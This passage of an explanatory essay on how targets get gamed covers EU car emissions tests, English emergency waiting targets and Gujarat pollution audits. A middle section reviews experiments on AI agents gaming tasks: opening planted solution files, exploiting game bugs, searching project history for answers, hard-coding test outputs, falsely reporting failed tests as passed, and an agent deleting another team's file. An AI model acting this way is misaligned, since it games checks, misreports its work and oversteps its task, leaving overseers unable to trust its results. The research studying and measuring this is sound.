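Carmakers still made some real improvements. Consumption on the road fell from 6.5 liters for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models, and about a third of the recorded progress was real. The cost model predicts a sudden collapse in real performance, which didn't happen. The pattern is closer to a mixture of real work and gaming, with gaming accounting for most of the recorded progress.

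### How much of the gap is deliberate?

A test can be unrealistic without anyone gaming it. Laboratory driving may be gentler than real driving, and company car drivers who don't pay for their own fuel have little reason to save it. Reynaert and Sallee accept that the gap before 2007 may mean only that the test didn't match Dutch driving. But a constant percentage error in the test wouldn't make the gap more than double.

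The gap is expressed as a percentage of official consumption, so some of its rise could come from the fall in that figure, from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014. If the test had always left out 1.2 liters, the gap would have grown from about 20% to 30% by the time the official figure reached 4 liters. This explains part of the increase at most, since the actual gap reached almost 55%, and Reynaert and Sallee also find a clear upward trend when they measure the gap in liters.

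Drivers may also have changed, for example by driving more efficient cars less carefully or using the air conditioning more. But diesels, which use about 30% less energy than gasoline cars, did not have the larger, faster-growing gap that this would produce. Because the same model appears in the records for several years, Reynaert and Sallee could also separate changes in the cars from changes in traffic or fuel prices. Allowing for the age of the cars made the most difference, lowering the estimated rise in the gap up to 2014 from 41 percentage points to 34.

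Their evidence that policy caused the rise depends mainly on timing, and they describe their evidence of gaming as suggestive. The limit affected every carmaker at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The case is better evidence about attaching a target to a test than about tightening an existing target, because carmakers had no binding limit to meet before. The gap did keep growing while the EU phased in the limit, from about 30% for 2012 models to more than 45% for 2014 models.

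I find it convincing that carmakers responded to the policy, but it is harder to say how much of that response was cheating. A carmaker might choose a technology that saves much more fuel in the laboratory than on the road because it wants to deceive the regulator, or because its engineers naturally work on what the company measures. Fuel records look the same in both cases. The difference matters when a regulator chooses between penalties and a more realistic test.

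### Why buyers may have gained

Reynaert and Sallee mainly ask who benefits from gaming. Buyers lose if they choose a car because of a false figure and it costs more to run than they expect. Honest compliance would also have hurt buyers, because carmakers would have had to raise prices or steer them toward less desirable cars. Gaming let carmakers avoid some of these changes, and competition led them to pass part of the savings on to buyers.

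In simulations based on European car sales, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from bad choices across a wide range of assumptions. Buyers therefore gained on balance, even when they fully believed the figures. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) reached the same conclusion in the published version. But the calculation leaves out the harm from the extra emissions, which the limit was meant to prevent. If a regulator has set a limit at the right level, gaming can't make society better off.

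This result helps explain why buyers don't necessarily object when a test is gamed. They see the lower price immediately, while most of the climate damage falls on other people.

### The Volkswagen software

The most famous emissions fraud involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. A carmaker that tapes over a seam can argue that the rules don't forbid it, but Volkswagen's software was outright tampering, because its purpose was to make the cars run differently in the test than on the road.

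US regulators quickly forced the cars off the market. Reynaert and Sallee doubt that regulators could have done this if most new cars had broken the rules, and they suspect that European carmakers felt safer gaming the CO2 test because their competitors were doing it too. A designer who relies on penalties may therefore find them hardest to impose when gaming is most widespread.

### A more realistic test

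In 2017, the EU began replacing the old procedure with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which is meant to represent real driving better. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry on-board fuel meters. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now check the official figures by testing cars already in use.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has tracked this gap. Its study *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap under the old test grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to a peak of about 37% in 2016. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. If one of these cars emitted 130 grams of CO2 per kilometer on the road, the old test would have rated it at 100 grams and the new one at about 120.

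The gap then began to grow again, but more slowly. In records that German drivers upload to Spritmonitor.de, it reached 12% for cars registered in 2023 and changed little in 2024. It grew by about 0.8 percentage points a year under the new test up to 2023, compared with an average of 2.2 points a year under the old one. The reform therefore removed much of the existing error and made further gaming harder, but we can't tell from its success how much of the old gap was deliberate.

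Yet between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, from 147 to 106 grams per kilometer, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Even that improvement came from the spread of electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%.

The real decline was probably somewhat larger than these estimates. For 2018, Díaz and colleagues relied mostly on the German drivers' records, and for 2023 they used the on-board meters, which tend to show a gap 5 to 7 percentage points larger. If the 2018 gap was 36% instead of 30%, real emissions fell by about 19% overall and by about 5% among cars with engines. Both declines are still much smaller than the official ones.

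### Plug-in hybrids

Much of the remaining gap comes from plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the grid. On average, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. Including them raises the average gap for cars registered between 2021 and 2023 from 18% to 47%. Volvo sells an unusually large share of plug-in hybrids, and its gap with them included was 163%.

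The official value depends on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that the rules assume is electric. Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 150 grams per kilometer when its engine runs. If the rules assume that 85% of driving is electric, the official value is 22.5 grams per kilometer. If the owner actually drives 25% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 112.5 grams per kilometer, five times as much.

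A longer electric range can make the error worse because it raises the utility factor, the share of driving assumed to be electric. If a bigger battery raises that share to 90% and the owner's habits don't change, the official value falls to 15 grams, but real emissions stay at 112.5. A carmaker under pressure can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids with longer ranges, without tampering with anything.

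Several studies have found that low electric use is the main cause. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* describes an analysis of about a million plug-in hybrids, which found emissions three to five times the official values for this reason. The weight of two drive systems also contributes, and newmobility.news (2026) notes that the engine often assists the motor even when the car is supposedly running on electricity.

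The gap has kept widening. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published by Transport & Environment (T&E) in September 2026, compares plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 with those registered in 2024. Their official average fell from 28 to 24 grams per kilometer, while their real average rose from 138 to 145, only 14% less than that of conventional cars. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but the figures come from EU data on 220,000 cars.

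The EU had planned to correct the utility factor in stages and made the first adjustment in 2025. In late November 2026, the Commission proposed postponing the next one until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission argues that the delay will give carmakers time to invest and encourage longer ranges. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The delay covers the cars with the highest assumed electric shares, whose official values change the most, proportionally, when that share is wrong.

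So the designers of this test found a large error, had the data to correct it and still delayed the correction. The view that designers can make gaming unprofitable assumes that they want to, but governments also want to protect their car industries.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

| Source and cars | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch fuel cards, 2014 models | Old | Almost 55% |
| German drivers' records, registered 2018 | Old | 30% |
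| German drivers' records, registered 2018 | New | About 8% |
| German drivers' records, registered 2023 | New | 12% |
| On-board meters, registered 2023, without plug-in hybrids | New | 19% |
| On-board meters, plug-in hybrids registered 2023 | New | 401% |

Part of the variation comes from differences in who drives the cars. The Dutch records come mainly from company cars whose drivers don't pay for fuel, while the German website attracts mostly private owners. An earlier ICCT study found that the gap for company cars was about 8 percentage points larger. On-board meters cover both groups, and companies register around 60% of new cars in Europe.

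The sample also affects the measured gap. Garages and inspectors usually read the meters when a car comes in for service, so data on new cars arrive slowly and may overrepresent expensive models that transmit them automatically. For conventional cars registered in 2023, the average gap was 22.9% before Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match registrations and 19.2% afterward. A similar bias may have affected the Commission's first results for 2021 cars. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives those gaps as 23.7% for gasoline and 18.1% for diesel.

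Carmakers used to dispute the ICCT's estimates on these grounds. Their trade association objected in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that drivers' records weren't fully representative and that on-board meters were the only official source. The criticism of the sample was fair, but the meters turned out to show a larger gap.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

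England's emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer a set share of patients within four hours of arrival. The government raised that share in stages from 90% to 98% by 2005, then lowered it to 95% in 2010, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, note that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

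Staff did game the target. Gruber and colleagues found a large spike in departures right at four hours. Doctors also admitted more patients, but these extra patients received hardly any additional treatment, which suggests that doctors admitted them to stop the clock. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Edwards and Black (2023) describe departments moving patients just before the deadline to accommodation that might be unsuitable, where they could end up waiting longer for treatment.

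New Zealand had similar trouble with a six-hour target. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals transferred patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, and sometimes stopped the clock before patients had left.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 English hospital trusts and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. Gruber and colleagues later found that the target distorted decisions about patients close to the deadline but probably saved lives.

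Gruber and colleagues used the spike in waiting times at four hours to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the target. They couldn't compare against hospitals without the target or against earlier years, because it applied everywhere and systematic waiting-time data didn't exist before 2004. They concluded that the target shortened the waits of affected patients by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients whose stays would otherwise have run past four hours left 59 minutes earlier on average.

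Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients, and the reduction after a year was still 3%. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same 21 minutes and 14%. The method assumes that staff didn't choose healthier patients to move before the deadline. The patients' recorded characteristics support this, though doctors may have noticed differences that weren't recorded.

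Shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to explain the lower mortality. When wards were crowded, the target's effect on admissions changed but its effect on waits stayed much the same, and the reduction in deaths hardly changed. The target's effect on waits differed with the severity of patients' conditions but its effect on admissions did not, and the reduction in deaths varied strongly. Most of the lives saved were among patients with conditions known to benefit from quick treatment.

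Other evidence is mixed. A systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* found that the target hadn't consistently improved clinical outcomes. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than 5 million English patients, which found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived. That study measured the danger of long waits, not the effect of the target, but Black (2022) used it in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* to argue against government plans to abolish the target.

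The mortality result is persuasive partly because hospitals were trying to meet a deadline, not to lower the death rate that the researchers used to judge the deadline. The result doesn't show what happened when the target rose from 90% to 98%. In interviews, managers, doctors and regulators said that hospitals cared more about the four-hour limit than about the required percentage. Strong pressure also didn't keep the target within reach. Hospitals as a whole had not met even the lower 95% standard since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* (2019).

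Gaming affected the true outcome differently in the two cases. Taping over a seam on a test car does nothing for the cars that customers drive. But a doctor who hurries a decision to meet a waiting-time target may get a patient to the right ward sooner, even if the doctor only wants to avoid a fine. Patients missed this benefit when hospitals stopped the clock or moved them to another queue, so such a target works better if the clock keeps running until the patient receives treatment.

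## Do AI systems cheat more when the task is harder?

Researchers can test the effect of difficulty more directly with AI agents than with European cars or English hospitals, whose history they can't rerun with a looser target. They give one model an easy and a hard version of the same task, leave the same exploit available in both, and count how often the model uses it. Most of these experiments found more cheating on harder tasks, but some found less.

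### Harder games with the same exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave models files to explore alongside games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games for language models. Among the files, they planted the game's solution and a copy of its source code with a deliberate bug. Software recorded whenever a model opened the solution or exploited the bug, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether it had cheated.

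The difficulty experiment used three games at five levels each. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the number of disks rose from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the researchers scrambled the board with between 5 and 50 random moves. Each of five models played every version ten times, for 750 runs in total. The share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

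Wordle is the closest of the three to a rising threshold, because the puzzle stays the same and only the standard for passing changes. The Tower of Hanoi shows most clearly how the gap between honest work and gaming grows with difficulty. An honest solution takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces the minimum to 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven. Using the bug saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest. As in the cost model, honest work gets harder much faster than gaming does.

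With only ten games for each combination, the individual rates are rough. If a model hacks half the time, its measured rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step in it.

The hacks also may not all have been cheating. The instructions allowed the models to use the files and didn't specify which ones were off limits. With two guesses at Wordle, even perfect play would usually fail, so a model may look through the files because it has little else to try. Roth and colleagues accept that some models may have opened a file out of curiosity. But in one hard Wordle game, the model described the bug in its written reasoning as a way to cheat, then planned how to exploit it.

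Raising the stakes had much less effect than raising the difficulty. Telling models they would be replaced if they lost hardly changed hack rates, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less. One possible reason, based on the cost model, is that a bigger prize makes a candidate more willing to enter but doesn't change which route to a pass is easier.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since applied the same method to real programming and command-line tasks to compare models and test whether warnings prevent cheating.

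### Making the exploit harder to find

Roth and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping Wordle the same and making the solution file harder to reach. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions told the model where the file was, and at the hardest, the researchers encrypted the file and hid it among decoys. Each model played 30 times at each level, and hacking fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every game when told where the file was and none when they had to look for it.

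An exploit is also easier to use the second time. Three models played sequences of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in each sequence. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This is the pattern to expect if most of the effort goes into finding the exploit, which a model only has to do once.

Training gives a model many more chances to find a loophole. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on math problems whose prompts gave away the answers. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. To make the loophole harder to use, they replaced the answer with a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the plain answer, the model earned almost the maximum reward within a few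 training steps. Each extra calculation step delayed this, but every version of the model eventually earned close to the maximum.

Making the exploit harder reduced cheating in the Wordle games but only delayed it in training, probably because training spreads the effort of finding an exploit over many problems. Suppose an exploit takes 1,000 units of effort to find and then saves 1 unit on each problem. A model that faces one problem has no reason to look for it, but over a training run of about 24,000 problems, as in this experiment, the exploit would save 24 times the effort of finding it. Hiding an exploit is therefore a weaker defense during training than during a single test.

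The experiment did not test a loophole that was as hard to use as the problem was to solve. A three-step sum is still much easier than most of the math it replaced, and the loophole was available on every problem. The result might be different if gaming were harder than honest work.

Wang and colleagues also devised a way to measure how much reasoning a cheat takes, by cutting off a model's written reasoning at various points and making it answer immediately. A model that had learned to use the leaked answers could earn its reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that solved the problem without them needed nearly all of it. The cheating model still wrote out a plausible derivation, so the length of its reasoning did not show how little of it was needed.

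### Searching for answers that aren't there

Cheating worked in those experiments, but *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models still try to cheat when cheating can't work. It used 20 programming tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. The projects' developers had already solved each task, so Gui blocked internet access and removed all project history after the point where the task began, leaving no copy of the official answer to find. Eight models attempted each task three times, for 480 runs.

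Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The models usually started with an honest attempt and began searching when it stalled. They looked first for later versions of the project, then in the internal storage of its version-control system, and finally through the rest of the machine.

More models tended to search for the answer when the task was harder. The two tasks on which no model searched were both simple: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label for a file format. Seven of the eight models searched on a task about when a compiler should produce debugging information.

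Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between attempts, reasoning that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail the tasks at the edge of their ability. This measure can't distinguish a task that models always solve from one they always fail. The results also record only whether a model searched in any of its three runs. Hard tasks probably take more commands, which gives a model more chances to do something that counts as a search.

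Gui interprets the searches as a *learned shortcut*. Developers often train coding models on real projects and sometimes leave the official answer in the project's history by mistake. A model rewarded for finding answers there could keep searching for them after developers remove them. Some of the models' reasoning fits this account. One model wrote that benchmark builders often copy a whole project, then searched for the later version that would contain the answer.

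But Gui did not examine how the models were trained, and an explanation based on effort makes a similar prediction. The models didn't know that their searches would fail. If a search takes 1 unit of effort and an honest solution takes 100, searching is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of success. If an honest solution takes only 2 units, the chance must be more than 50%. A model that weighed effort sensibly would therefore search mostly on hard tasks, even though every search failed. The models may have learned their estimate of the chance in training.

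### Harder tasks with less cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models cheated less often on harder problems. They trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle that the models could either solve or pass by altering the test. They then checked whether the models cheated on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the more difficult LeetCodeDataset. Each problem came with up to three visible tests, and a solution counted as cheating if it copied the expected answers or returned a fixed value to satisfy the tests.

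| Model after training | Cheats among passes on HumanEval | Cheats among passes on LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

These are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests. If harder problems had only made honest passes rarer, the shares would have risen. Instead, successful cheats became rarer by a larger factor than honest passes did. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems also made cheating harder. That would fit the cost model, but they didn't measure it, and copying three known answers doesn't obviously get much harder on a harder problem. The two sets may also differ in other ways that affect cheating.

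*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains a more surprising exception. The researchers asked seven agents to build statistical models that predict accurately on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, honest analysis could find a real pattern, but the test cases overlapped with the training data, so an agent could score higher by looking values up. In the third, the labels were random coin flips, so no honest method could expect to be right more than half the time on new cases.

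Prasad and colleagues found hacking in only 16.3% of runs on the impossible task, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two tasks and 57.1% overall. If cheating depended only on how hard a task was to complete honestly, the impossible task should have had the highest rate.

Part of the difference comes from how hacking was counted. On the random task, agents often read the test labels, which they were allowed to use only through the scoring program. The AI judges counted this as hacking only if it affected the final submission. The two judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others. One found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

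The exploits weren't equally tempting either. On the other two tasks, an agent could raise its score using only the training data, with methods that can look like ordinary statistics. The judges counted a submission as hacking even if normal optimization had led the agent to a flawed result, so some of these passes may be accidental, but many probably came from deliberate gaming. Six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges flagged.

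The effect of dataset size only weakly supports the link with difficulty. Hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues expect that this is because a real pattern is easier to find in more data. But the random task has no pattern to find, and a larger dataset makes its exploit harder. An agent that tries 20 worthless models and keeps the one with the best public score can expect to score about 71% by luck with 20 public test cases, but less than 51% with 20,000. On the task where test cases shared a source with the training data, hacking didn't fall as the dataset grew, perhaps because the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score.

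Before building *BaitBench*, the same researchers tried to provoke cheating by setting unattainable targets. They asked agents to improve the training of a small language model and gave them less computing time. In these small preliminary experiments, they saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that the results were needed for a funding demonstration. Prasad and colleagues suggest that an agent with an open-ended task can always find another legitimate adjustment to make, so its honest options may never seem to run out.

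### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that no correct solution can pass them. A model should report the problem and accept failure, and any pass is cheating. In the cost model, an honest pass has infinite cost, so the only options left are gaming the test and giving up.

According to Khalifa and colleagues, leading models have cheated on up to 76% of the benchmark's more realistic tasks. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for models anyone can download. Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs on one impossible task and 41% on another. Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42% of its runs.

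The same Qwen model cheated at different rates on two equally impossible tasks, so impossibility alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. In preliminary runs on solvable programming problems, Gemma solved the problems and never used an available but forbidden function that returned the answer. That record would have been a poor guide to its behavior on impossible tasks.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied what happens inside a model before it cheats. They had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as restoring a chair or tuning a piano, some going well and some going badly. None of the stories mentioned cheating. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on the two kinds of story to derive a measure they call *task badness*. The measure rose when they told a model that it had failed more times, and leveled off after about ten failures.

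On an impossible task, they compared 48 Qwen runs that ended in cheating with 48 that didn't. Task badness rose by more than half over the ten turns before a cheat but hardly changed in the other runs. After the cheat, it fell almost to the level of runs on a solvable version of the task. But Qwen didn't cheat at a fixed level of task badness. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level typical of a cheat. A rise within a run was more informative about cheating than any particular level.

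The researchers then changed Qwen's internal activity directly. On the task with a 97% cheating rate, moderately reducing task badness lowered the rate to 39%. On the task with a 41% rate, increasing task badness raised the rate to 87%. With the moderate reduction, Qwen still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but it submitted honest attempts for longer.

The model's rate of cheating fell by more than half even though the task was still impossible, the exploit was the same, and the model had identified both facts. This drop is hard to explain by saved effort alone, so how long a model persists before it turns to an exploit matters separately.

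A stronger reduction eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. A designer who looked only at the cheating rate would have counted this as a complete success.

The findings vary between models. In Gemma, task badness also rose before cheating on the impossible tasks, and changing it moved the cheating rate in the same direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model cheated. The experiments covered only one or two tasks per model, and the artificial changes in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat. Natural variation in task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

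### How much depends on the model

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

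The developer isn't the whole explanation, since Gray Swan gives a rate of only 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker also counts more than gaming a score as cheating. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

A low rate may reflect skill as well as restraint, because the same task is easier for a more capable model, which then has less to gain from an exploit. The tracker's averages can't separate the two, so these rates aren't a reliable measure of each model's disposition to cheat.

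A model's rate also depends on the kind of exploit. Roth and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues tested four of the same models.

| Model | Hack rate in TextArena games | Hack rate in *BaitBench* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

The two columns count different things, so their rates aren't comparable, but the models also rank differently in each, which would be unexpected if each model had one general tendency to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest rate in the games and the highest in *BaitBench*. Kimi's rate in *BaitBench* is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. Even within the games, models differed in how they cheated. OpenAI's o3 opened hidden solutions in 29% of its sequences but never read an opponent's private instructions,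 while GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% and read private instructions in 60%.

### What training contributes

Thaman found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show what causes the differences in exploit rates. To narrow down the cause, Thaman compared two closely related DeepSeek models and found that the one with more reinforcement learning cheated substantially more on identical tasks.

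Khalifa and colleagues have stronger evidence because they controlled the training. They trained eight models on the arithmetic puzzle with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. In both, cheating rose sharply at about the time honest performance stopped improving. We would expect this if models cheat once the easy improvements run out and cheating takes less effort than further honest progress.

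The researchers then had the other six models study about 15,600 worked examples before the same reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples and had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of them contained cheats. The models hardly cheated after studying the examples, but reinforcement learning made them cheat more, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the examples with cheats and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

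The puzzles and the exploit were identical in both cases, so differences in difficulty or opportunity can't explain the change. But training doesn't affect every model equally, since Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and still hardly cheated. The models were also small and the exploit was obvious, and larger models may develop the habit in other ways.

### Cost, habit or opportunity

Habits learned in training best explain the differences between models. Removing fewer than 200 bad examples from one model's training cut its cheating from 96% to almost nothing, with the puzzles and the exploit unchanged. The effort of cheating, relative to solving the task honestly, better explains when a given model cheats. It explains why cheating rose with difficulty in the games and fell when the solution was harder to reach, and it may explain the lower rates on LeetCodeDataset. Opportunity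 can matter just as much, but mainly as a precondition. The two models that hacked every Wordle game when they knew where the answer was, and none when they didn't, probably had the same habits throughout.

Difficulty alone is therefore a poor predictor. A harder task leads to more cheating if the exploit stays about as easy to use, the model notices it, and training has left the model willing to use it. The first position is right about many programming tests, where all three conditions often hold, but none of these experiments supports it as a general rule.

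Even a constant rate of cheating can make a pass on a demanding threshold unreliable, as the earlier base-rate calculation shows. If a model cheats successfully in 0.8% of its attempts at every level of difficulty, fewer than 2% of its passes are false when half of its honest attempts pass, but 89% are false when only one honest attempt in 1,000 does.

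## Do independent audits and automatic monitors close the gap?

If even a small, constant rate of cheating can spoil a demanding test, the designer has to lower that rate. The best experimental evidence that better auditing can do this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the audit rules for about half the factories in their sample, kept the old rules for the rest, and had independent engineers repeat many of the measurements.

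### Auditors chosen by the factories

In 1995, farmers took Gujarat's government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the High Court required highly polluting plants to commission an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

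Under the scheme, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and close a plant that filed no report. But auditors depended on plants for business, and a plant that expected a bad report could hire another auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

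The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded this limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the engineers back-checked the same plants, they found 59% above the limit and only 19% in that range.

### What bunching can reveal

Economists call a cluster of results just on the passing side of a limit *bunching*. It is a useful warning sign because a designer can see it in the scores without remeasuring anything.

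Bunching can occur without gaming. Cleaning up costs money, so an honest plant may do just enough to meet the limit. Or a regulator under industry pressure may have set the limit where most plants can narrowly meet it. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations because the back-check readings didn't bunch. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty plants would have no reason to make clean ones look worse, so many auditors were probably writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

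Bunching also depends on cheats stopping near the limit. In the cost model they do, because each extra unit of gaming takes some effort. An auditor can invent a very low reading as easily as a moderate one, though a moderate one may attract less attention. The ReLU kernel's speedup of 374 wouldn't have shown up as bunching at a bar of 10, so a smooth set of scores isn't evidence of honesty.

### The new audit rules

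The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them followed the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.

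Engineers from independent colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew about these checks, but in the first year the researchers set no explicit penalty for a bad result.

In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

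Suppose an auditor invents readings on 12 visits, which is a year's work at four plants. If each visit independently has a 20% chance of a back-check, the engineers have a 93% chance of checking at least one of them. Because each auditor makes many visits, a dishonest auditor is much easier to catch than any particular dirty plant.

### Effects on reports and pollution

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. The last two rows combine eight air and water pollutants.

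| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate reports at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate back-checks at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

The gap between reported and back-checked compliance fell from 29 percentage points to 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers who did the back-checks.

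Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so the change can't be due to better auditors.

Plants knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their pollution controls that day and turn them off afterward. The back-check would then make an honest auditor appear to have underreported pollution. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to do this more under the new rules, if anything, which would make the reform look less effective than it was.

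About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

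The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. Its records show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Plants therefore had little to fear from honestly reporting a small violation.

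The reform made the measurement much more accurate, but most of the plants that had been passing falsely now failed rather than improving enough to pass. To get candidates to improve, a designer also has to attach consequences to failure, and Gujarat's regulator did that only for plants far above the official limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

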